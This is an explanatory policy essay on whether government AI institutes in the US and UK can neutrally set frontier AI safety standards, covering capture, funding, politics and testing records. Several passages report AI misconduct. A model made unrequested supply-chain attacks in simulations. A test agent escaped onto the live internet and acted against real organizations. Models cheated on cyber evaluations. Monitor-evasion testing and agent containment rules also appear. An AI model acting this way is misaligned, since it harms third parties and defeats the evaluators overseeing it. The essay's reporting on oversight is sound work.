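# Can a neutral standards body credibly set best-in-class AI safety standards?

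## What a standards body does, and what "neutral", "credible" and "best-in-class" mean

A standards body is an organization that writes specifications, called standards, for how to make, test or manage something, so that buyers, sellers and governments can all refer to the same text. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) alone has more than 24,000, according to *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report on what AI could learn from standards in older industries.

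Developers and governments have not yet agreed on a text that defines good safety practice for the most capable AI models. Several governments run institutes that test these models. Some people want such an institute to also set best-in-class safety standards, as a neutral party that rival companies and countries could all trust. Others think no government institute could fill that role, and want someone else to set the standards.

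Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. By July 2026 the head of each had published a proposal for outside testing and common rules, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. In September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, and on 3 December the White House set deadlines for it. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have "minimum internal standards" for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

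An auditor needs a standard to audit against. Under the accord, that standard will be whatever each company writes for itself, at least at first. The companies can apparently also pick their own evaluators and need not publish the findings (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. Of these, the SAFE AI Act would have the government set safety standards that models must meet, while the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

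### Five jobs, and a kettle

People who call for a standards body usually want it to do more than write standards. According to Axios, the three executives proposed bodies that "set standards, certify compliance and can limit access" to dangerous systems. In older industries, separate organizations often do these jobs.

The first step is to write the standard. For kettles, a committee of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does this, and its members include engineers from manufacturers and test laboratories. The standard limits, for example, how much current may leak into metal that a user can touch, and covers what happens when the kettle boils dry.

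Next, a laboratory tests a sample kettle by running it empty, measuring the leakage current and pulling on the cord. Its finding is how much current leaked. Whether that is too much depends on the limit in the standard, which the laboratory did not choose.

A certifier then reviews the results, perhaps inspects the factory, and states that the kettle meets the standard. British law does not require an outside certificate for a kettle, and the maker may declare that the kettle complies. Many makers pay for a certifier's mark anyway, because shops and buyers trust it.

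The United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredits laboratories and certifiers after checking that they are competent and independent. Local trading standards officers handle enforcement, with statutory power to take a dangerous kettle off the shelves and prosecute the seller. Following the recognized standard helps the maker because the law presumes that a kettle built to it is safe until somebody shows otherwise.

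The division is not complete even for kettles, since BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells certification. But it means a buyer need not trust any single organization with everything. A manufacturer's engineer can argue for a loose limit but doesn't run the test, and the laboratory that runs it can't also loosen the limit, even if it is lenient with its customers.

ISO and the IEC use the term "conformity assessment" to cover testing, inspection, auditing, certification and accreditation. Narayanan and colleagues quote them as defining it as a demonstration that a product fulfills specified requirements. For frontier AI, those requirements are mostly missing.

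### The organizations, and which jobs they do today

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is a measurement agency in the Commerce Department with no power to regulate. It houses the government's AI testing center, which has had three names in three years. The United States announced the center as the US AI Safety Institute at an AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, according to the wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. On 3 June 2025 (date from Carvao, 2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

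In the autumn of 2026 the center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that President Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the government's term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". This change looks cosmetic. The mission list on the center's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, matches the one in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 change was more substantial, and Carvao read it at the time as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

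Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month the United States announced one. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

ISO (founded in 1947) and IEC (1906) are consensus standards bodies. Committees of interested parties write their standards by broad agreement, and countries take part through their national standards organizations. ISO and IEC share a committee for AI. CEN (1961) and CENELEC (1973) do similar work for Europe, with CENELEC covering electrical matters, and the European Commission has asked them to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act.

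Of the five jobs, the two government institutes mainly do testing and a little writing. NIST states that CAISI's mission is to develop guidelines and best practices, help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The mission does not include certifying, accrediting or enforcing. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is typical of its work. UK AISI also tests models by agreement with developers. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes technical guidance that UK AISI published in October 2026 on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models.

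The United States has had testing, and something like enforcement, without a written standard to connect the two. In July Axios reported that Washington had already stepped in twice that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models over fears about their hacking abilities. An executive order in June did not supply a standard or compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the center limit how fast a company's models may grow in capability, which would change the center's position a good deal.

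### Neutral, credible, best-in-class

A body is *neutral* if it has no stake in which firm, country or party gains from a standard or a finding. Scrupulous staff don't make a body neutral if it loses money whenever they report bad news. A body can also be neutral between some parties but not others. For example, a national institute might have no preference between two American developers but strongly prefer an American developer to a Chinese one.

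A body is *credible* if parties with conflicting interests believe it and have good reason to. A certificate that everyone trusts but nobody has checked is not credible by this definition, and neither is sound work that a rival government dismisses unread. Neutrality helps with credibility but does not guarantee it, since an institute with no stake in the outcome would still know very little if it had no access to the models. A body with an obvious interest can publish a believable result if it describes its method and its opponents can repeat the test.

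A frontier AI standard has to be credible to many groups, including the big developers, the smaller firms that would have to comply, the public, and foreign governments. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be slow to accept an American body that American companies pay for (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations).

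*Best-in-class* describes how demanding a standard is. A minimum standard sets the lowest acceptable level, and most firms can meet it. The kettle standard is an example, and an established maker expects to pass. A best-in-class standard sits at or above the level of the best current practice, so most firms fall short when it is first published. Most everyday standards are minimum standards, and many codify what careful firms already do. Standards from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, are not meant to be novel and draw heavily on the work of consensus bodies, according to speakers at the workshops on which Narayanan and colleagues based their paper. Even so, a new OSHA rule can take 10 to 12 years.

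A body will find it harder to stay neutral when it sets a best-in-class standard than when it sets a lower one. If the standard follows the leading firm's practice, that firm complies at no cost while its rivals pay to catch up, so every developer has a reason to argue that its own methods are the best. "Best" is also relative. If no developer knows how to control a certain kind of model, even the best practice may be unsafe, which is why the definition says "at or above".

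### Five ways to lose neutrality

There are several ways a standards body can acquire a stake, and most arguments about AI standards concern one of them.

1. Who pays? The money may come from taxes, from a levy on the industry, from fees that the tested firm pays, or from donors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that funding for the body he proposes would "likely mostly come from industry", in a passage that The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reproduced. Donors can have interests too. AVERI, a nonprofit that OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage set up to promote independent audits, has accepted money from an insurer that writes AI standards of its own, as Fortune (2026) reported.
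2. Who appoints and dismisses? The US institute lost its first name, and some of its purpose, through an announcement by one cabinet secretary.
3. Who supplies the information? Developers now grant access to their models at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to Nguyen and colleagues. An evaluator who needs the next model has some reason to be gentle about this one.
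4. Where do the staff come from, and where do they go next? Much of the expertise sits inside the companies. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules strong enough that evaluation does not become "a waystation to frontier company employment".
5. What else must the body promote? CAISSI has instructions to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" and to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That is a stake in which country gains, written into the mission, though it need not favor one American firm over another.

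Economists call it capture when a public body's decisions favor the industry it deals with. George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A government can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors. A few firms share the gain, so each has good reason to spend money and effort on winning it, while the cost is spread over so many customers that each loses too little to organize or even notice. Politicians need votes and funds, so the firms tend to get their way. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, and found looser limits where farmers ran many trucks and stricter ones where trucks threatened the railroads' business. Capture doesn't require bribery, and it doesn't always happen. For example, Congress passed the pollution laws of the 1970s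 over the objections of the manufacturers who had to obey them.

Stigler was writing about bodies that can compel compliance. Voluntary guidance keeps nobody out of a market, so companies may have little reason to capture the institute that publishes it until a statute, a government buyer or an insurer requires them to follow it. Smaller companies already expect this. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reported. Axios described a more practical concern, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, while startups do not.

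Governments can also bias a standards body's decisions. In political capture, the government in office influences a public body's decisions to suit itself, perhaps to get a kinder report on a national champion or a harsher one on a foreign rival. A body that is well protected against one kind of capture can still be very vulnerable to the other. Tax funding, for example, keeps out developers' money but gives ministers control of the budget.

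### Who wants what

There are five positions on who should set the standards, but the people who hold them are not in fixed camps. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI each proposed something different from Hassabis, yet *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies have since joined Google in planning an industry standards body, at present without government oversight. Everyone in the table's first row wants an agency that can stop a release, which CAISSI cannot do today.

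| Who should set or check the standard | Who holds the position, or comes closest |
|---|---|
| A government institute or agency | Amodei, who wants a federal agency with power to block a model from the first day; the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, which relies on government testers |
| An industry-funded body under government supervision | Hassabis, whose model is FINRA, the body that polices US stockbrokers at the brokers' expense |
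| Licensed private verifiers | Senator Adam Schiff (MONITOR Act) and Representative Lori Trahan (FRONTIER Act), whose bills rely on independent verification organizations; Brundage's AVERI comes close |
| Formal consensus standards bodies | The European Union, which looks to CEN and CENELEC for standards under its AI Act |
| An international body | Altman, who wants a US-led forum that certifies both companies and countries |

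## The case for a government institute as standard-setter

A government institute has no model to sell. Taxes pay for it, so it loses no income when it reports that a model is dangerous, and a developer that dislikes the result can't switch to a more lenient tester. Jake Taylor helped set up the American center at NIST in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that the industry-funded body Hassabis wants would, by contrast, leave the companies measuring themselves.

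Governments also know things that companies don't. To judge whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, a tester needs to know which steps usually defeat people who try, and governments classify much of that knowledge. OpenAI itself made this argument in its June 2026 blueprint for federal law, which listed classified intelligence and expertise in biological and cyber defense among the things no private company can replicate. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique of the blueprint, Khan (2026) agrees that these assets are real but says that American agencies lack working arrangements for clearances and data-sharing, so a model tester cannot easily draw on them. Britain seems further along. The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) describes close work between UK AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and defence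 science agencies.

Outsiders cannot repeat secret tests, so Taylor wants the American center to publish one tier of evaluations and keep another classified. Taylor answers the worry that this would teach an adversary what to evade by noting that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are also public. This reply is weaker for biology. An encryption method can be public because the key stays secret, but a list of the hard steps in making a biological weapon may itself be the information that needs protecting.

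Developers may also be more open with a body that can't punish them. A regulator that finds a fault can fine the company or ban the product, so the company's lawyers have reason to hand over little more than the law requires. A non-regulatory institute can only pass on what it found. Frontier companies have let UK AISI attack the monitors they run internally to catch misbehaving AI, and in July 2026 it described early lessons from that work. A company would probably hesitate to show an enforcement agency how to get past those monitors. Nobody has compared the two, though, so this argument rests more on incentives than on evidence.

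Somebody must also decide how much risk is acceptable, which is only partly a technical question. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that a government accountable to Parliament must make such decisions. An institute's engineers could then write down good practice, and ministers, whom voters can remove, would choose how much of it to require.

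### From a private agreement to a public guideline

Testing starts with an agreement, because neither institute can force a developer to share a model. UK AISI has working arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, among others. The developer gives the testers access, often before release, and the testers give the model tasks such as breaking into a simulated computer network. In its *Incident Report*, UK AISI describes the conditions as "deliberately permissive". The model can reach the open internet, and the testers switch off some of its safety filters to learn what it could do for an attacker.

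The findings go to national security agencies and to the developer, which can fix a weak safeguard before launch. The public may learn of them later from the institute's posts or from the system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model and how it was tested.

Testers learn from repeated testing what makes a result trustworthy, and they write that down as guidance. At NIST, this may begin with a workshop. More than 400 people attended one in May 2026 on handling AI incidents, and NIST has since published what they said (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). After a workshop, NIST writes a draft, and anyone may comment on it.

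NIST took comments on its draft guide to automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that software both poses and marks, until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Researchers at Princeton submitted findings on how reliably AI agents perform (Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). A coalition of civil rights groups welcomed the draft and asked NIST to expand it (*Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026). A civil rights group has less money than OpenAI to spend on writing comments, but it gets the same deadline, which it couldn't expect if the companies wrote the guide among themselves.

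### Britain's record

UK AISI is the stronger of the two institutes by budget and staff. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the American center has about $15 million for 2026, a third of it from a loan. UK AISI has almost six times as much money, or a little under $90 million a year, and more than three times the staff.

Transformer reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American center. Developers choose what to include in a system card, and the center may have reported problems through classified channels. Still, the companies had no obligation to credit a foreign government's testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in total before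 release, a figure that comes from the annual report of UK AISI's own department.

UK AISI also publishes findings that reflect badly on its partners. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out supply-chain attacks (planting malicious code in software that other people install) without being asked, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The institute depends on the goodwill of several companies, including OpenAI, so this is decent evidence that it is neutral between developers. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could see what the institute had decided not to publish.

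In December 2025 the institute released its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of tests. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, models matched or beat human experts in several areas, and the strength of safeguards varied a lot between developers. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior in the tests.

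That last finding held true for about seven months. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The institute disclosed a week later that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, an agent had gone onto the live internet and acted against real people and organizations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It restarted most testing around the beginning of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

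This is awkward for a body that might tell developers how to contain their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had comparable failures the same summer, but a best-in-class standard-setter ought to do better than the industry. The quick disclosure counts in the institute's favor.

The institute's most widely used product is Inspect, a free software toolkit for running model tests, which it released in 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. UK AISI says it published more of its testing system in June 2026 as a "playbook" for organizations that want to build their own platform. Inspect is not a standard, because no written rule requires tests to use it. But shared tools can serve some of the same purpose, because two laboratories that run the same code can compare their results.

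In 2024 UK AISI described its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. By October 2026 it was moving towards writing standards. The prime minister had promised in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems, and on 12 October the institute named the practices it thought developers most urgently needed, particularly for risks that now arise during training, before any release. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explicitly denies seeking to mandate anything. The institute hopes to work out best practice with developers, which "could later inform formal technical standards". A British best-in-class standard is therefore at least two steps away, because the institute and the developers have to agree on the practices and somebody then has to turn them into a specification.

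### America's record

The American center has a longer testing record than its budget would suggest. Together with UK AISI, it examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and it later signed testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. It also has an agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined, and one with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation when agencies choose AI products. NIST's list of recent work includes assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, three Chinese models with openly released weights, which the center could download without asking the developers. In July 2026 NIST added a platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Exclusive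 data helps because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill.

All of that is testing. A finding about GLM-5.3 tells a reader what GLM-5.3 can do and sets no requirement for the next model.

The center's written guidance is closer to a standard, though most of it concerns how to run a test. Besides the benchmark guide, it includes a draft framework for designing evaluations, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until October 2026. Another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Comments on that draft close on 22 February 2027.

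Standards for testers are worth having. UK AISI found in July 2026 that models cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, and separately that a model's measured ability changes with how much computing power it is allowed to use. Two competent laboratories could therefore publish quite different scores for the same model. A written method would standardize the test conditions, but it would not set a limit on acceptable results, just as agreeing how to measure a kettle's leakage current does not set the maximum allowed.

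The center founded an international network of institutes in November 2024, which now has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Britain. In February 2026 the network published a list of practices for automated evaluations that its members had agreed on. Much of the list reflects the center's work, such as the draft benchmark guide, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In July the network completed its first full guidance document in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The February agreement is a good sign for supporters of government institutes, because nine other members accepted practices that drew heavily on an American draft. But China is not a member, and NIST lists countering "authoritarian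 influence" among its reasons for taking part, so the agreement is little evidence of whether rivals would trust the center.

One American document does tell developers what to do. In October 2026 the center, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to restrict an agent's network access, to a list of approved destinations if possible, and to build a way to shut the agent down fast. They should assume that it will often find and exploit mistakes in their security. They should also tell the government about incidents and share information publicly.

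The document also defines a "control incident" as a case where an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the limits its operator set. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent. Without a shared definition like this, different companies' incident counts can't be meaningfully compared.

Parts of this guidance are arguably best-in-class. Several leading developers, and UK AISI, had let agents under test reach outside systems only weeks earlier, so a strict list of approved destinations was above common practice when the agencies recommended it. The agencies also published within three months of the summer's first disclosures, whereas a new OSHA rule can take a decade. But phrases such as "where possible" give an auditor little basis for failing anybody, and the agencies left a common scale for incident severity to future work. The guidance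 is still good, and a committee could probably turn it into an auditable standard.

### Who wants the institute strengthened, and what they would gain

Calls to strengthen the center date back to its renaming in June 2025, when Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The current proposals differ most in the power they would give the government over a model. Transformer describes the two bills in the table, and Khan describes the OpenAI blueprint. Dario Amodei made the fourth proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

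| Proposal | What the government's testers would get | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Up to $20 million in funding, a basis in law, and a study of moving the center out of NIST | None added |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million, and a place in the Commerce Department outside NIST | The center would license private auditors; developers would have to hire one but not follow its advice |
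| OpenAI's blueprint | A stronger center that leads federal testing and learns to measure how far AI speeds up AI research | A compulsory test before release, with no power to block; if the test runs late, the developer may release anyway |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testing and evaluators inside the labs | Government could block risky training; a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

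The first bill's $20 million would let the center do what it does now "a little bit better, and a little bit more", the legal researcher Charlie Bullock told Transformer. The bill's main benefit would be to give the center a basis in law. Without one, an administration can reshape or sideline the center on its own, and the current one has already removed a director after four days. The law would also make the center answer to Congress as well as to the commerce secretary. Taylor wants Congress to pay for test teams inside the companies, which the center lacked the money and access to set up in 2023.

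OpenAI would gain a good deal from its own proposal. The blueprint would replace state laws in California, New York and Illinois with one federal framework. The center would develop its test methods with the companies it tests, and could not stop a release whatever it found. Khan warns that Congress might cancel the state laws before the federal methods exist, which would leave developers subject to neither. Khan also thinks the government could hire the talent and do the testing itself, which might be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry, since there are only about five frontier developers.

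Amodei's plan would restrict Anthropic more than OpenAI's plan would restrict OpenAI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, nevertheless called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some logic, because a few months' wait might put a smaller rival out of business, on top of the compliance costs that already worry startups. The rule would then protect the companies that asked for it.

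Defenders can reply that the heaviest duties would fall on whoever has the strongest model, currently Anthropic and its nearest rivals, while a startup far from the frontier would have none. OpenAI similarly says its blueprint targets only the gravest risks and spares small firms. But Khan points out that the required audits and tests would still burden any startup that tried to reach the frontier, and that the size of the burden depends on a threshold nobody has written down. Amodei's plan can be judged the same way. Sacks's charge of capture is weak if the threshold is high and the government pays for the testing, but it has some merit if the threshold is low and each developer pays for its own.

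One argument for a government institute is that companies can be frank with testers who have no power over them. Amodei's plan also gives up that advantage, because it would let the government halt training. Supporters of a government institute have to decide how much candor to give up for control. OpenAI's version would preserve more candor, which also serves OpenAI's interests.

### Why follow a standard that nobody must obey?

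The obvious objection to relying on today's institutes is that everybody can ignore them. When Washington restricted Mythos and Fable in the summer of 2026, Transformer reported that the center had tested at least one of the models days before, but that its results seem to have had little influence on the decision. The Commons committee calls UK AISI's work invaluable but lists the lack of legal power to see models as a gap. It points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when a company and the institute disagree about safety.

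Part of the objection comes from confusing writing a standard with enforcing one. The IEC can't ban a kettle from sale either. An institute's standard could gain force as the kettle standard did, once laws, buyers and certifiers refer to it. Taylor thinks government purchasing is the quickest route. Agencies could refuse to buy an AI system without evidence from the center's public tests, much as federal rules for cryptographic modules created a market for validated ones. For Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI set the requirements for firms that evaluate models for critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them.

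The White House accord offers an even earlier opportunity. The companies that signed it must soon have internal standards, and the ten practices from October are already written and could serve as those standards. Auditors would then be checking against standards the companies did not write, and this would require no new law.

The vulnerabilities in the system cards suggest that companies already act on the institutes' advice when they could ignore it. But repairing a weak safeguard is fairly easy, and holding back a finished model for three months could make a developer lose its lead. Companies' record of following easy advice is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to more demanding advice.

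In the committee's view, Britain lacks a power to stop a release in the expensive cases and should create one. The committee also describes UK AISI as a center of expertise, not a regulator. That suggests the institute would test models and write standards, while another part of government would decide whether to stop a release. This would keep the testers out of enforcement, but it would preserve only some of developers' candor, because they would know that anything they showed the testers might reach the official who could block the launch.

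## The case that a government institute cannot be neutral

The government that pays for an institute has its own interests in AI. Critics of the American center start with its mission. According to NIST, the center must oppose foreign regulation, secure American dominance of standards, and serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) gave the center five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI win adoption abroad, tracking the competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries.

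A tester with these aims can still measure honestly, but the aims matter more when the center writes a standard. Suppose it drafted a standard for containing AI agents, and a Chinese developer already met it while two American developers did not. The center should publish the standard on safety grounds, but its mission gives it a reason to delay or weaken it, and foreign governments can see that conflict. National delegations at ISO also push for their own industries, but they need the support of delegations that are pushing for other countries' industries.

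Soon after the 2025 renaming, Oduro (2025) argued in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the center was no longer interested in international collaboration, only in capture. Oduro, who works at the research institute Data & Society, admits that the original institute also served American interests and that civil society groups had already struggled to get it to address bias and discrimination.

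The content of American guidance also changes with elections. NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and in its 2025 AI Action Plan the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Supporters of the change would say the previous administration put them there for political reasons. A company in Seoul deciding whether to adopt the framework may not care who is right, but it can see that the text could change again after the next election.

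### Promoter, buyer, investor and export controller

The US government openly promotes American AI. Its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race and adds "We intend to win it". It also describes exporting the whole American technology stack to allies, "from chips to models to standards", so the government is promoting American standards as well as American products.

The government is also a large customer of AI companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", the administration designated the company a supply chain risk in early 2026, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By May the White House was writing guidance that would let agencies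 get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

The government's best-known holding in the industry is in the chipmaker Intel. Intel announced in August 2025 that the government would take a stake of just under 10 percent in a deal with the Commerce Department, the center's parent. In December 2025 President Trump said that the government would take a quarter of the revenue from Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China. Although neither arrangement gives the government a reason to prefer one frontier developer to another, both give it a reason to want AI companies to keep buying chips, and a strict safety standard might slow those purchases.

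The Commerce Department also controls exports. On 12 June 2026 it imposed controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the company took them offline entirely, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House cited a security concern, saying Anthropic had made Mythos available to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. But an anonymous source familiar with the administration's thinking also complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences".

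The push to reopen access was also political. Transformer reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Wiles as a political strategist who had not usually handled AI policy.

Within about six months, the government had treated Anthropic as a supplier, a security risk, a test subject and a target for export controls. Its dispute with the company makes it hard to assume that a national institute would stay neutral even among American companies, which it might be expected to favor over Chinese ones.

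### What happened to the center in 2026

The year's trouble began in April, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the institute's director. Burns lasted four days. The trade publication MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realizing Burns had worked for Anthropic. The department said only that it had "decided to move in a different direction", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

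Burns would have been testing two former employers, so one could defend the removal as protecting neutrality. But if the White House was applying a general rule against former lab employees, it did so unevenly, since Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety that summer.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from an approach that had put speed first. Later that month the department removed the details from its website without explanation. The removal didn't cancel the agreements, and testing continued, but it made it harder for outsiders to know what the companies had agreed to.

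On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate testing process. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are to build a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers who choose to take part then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days.

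The director of the NSA sets the standard in secret and makes the final decision on which models cross it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticizes this arrangement because outsiders cannot catch mistakes, and adds that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The NSA director also decides when to share the assessments with developers, according to a letter from Republican senator Ted Budd to two White House officials (Budd, 2026).

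The center is not one of the three agencies, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, Gizmodo reported. CISA, which is one of the three, may struggle with the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NDTV reported that the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman became acting head while remaining director of NIST. The White House did not name the center as a participant when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and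 fixing software vulnerabilities, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy, which fears that the secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption, sued for the document (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

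Test questions should be kept secret for good reasons, but the case for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. A developer can't build to a standard it hasn't seen, and one that fails can't check whether a rival was treated the same way. The government's quarrel with Anthropic makes unequal treatment a practical concern.

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the center, so White House involvement seems to go back to April. On 8 November *Staff at the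 US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cited two former government officials who said that officials at the center had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP they feared that findings could be changed or toned down to suit the technology industry.

### The budget and the missing reports

The AP puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, the amount Congress provides. Transformer puts it at $15 million because it adds one year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. As a result, the British institute's budget is eight times the center's by the AP's count and almost six times by Transformer's. The AP's figure is the better guide to what the center can count on, since the loan runs out.

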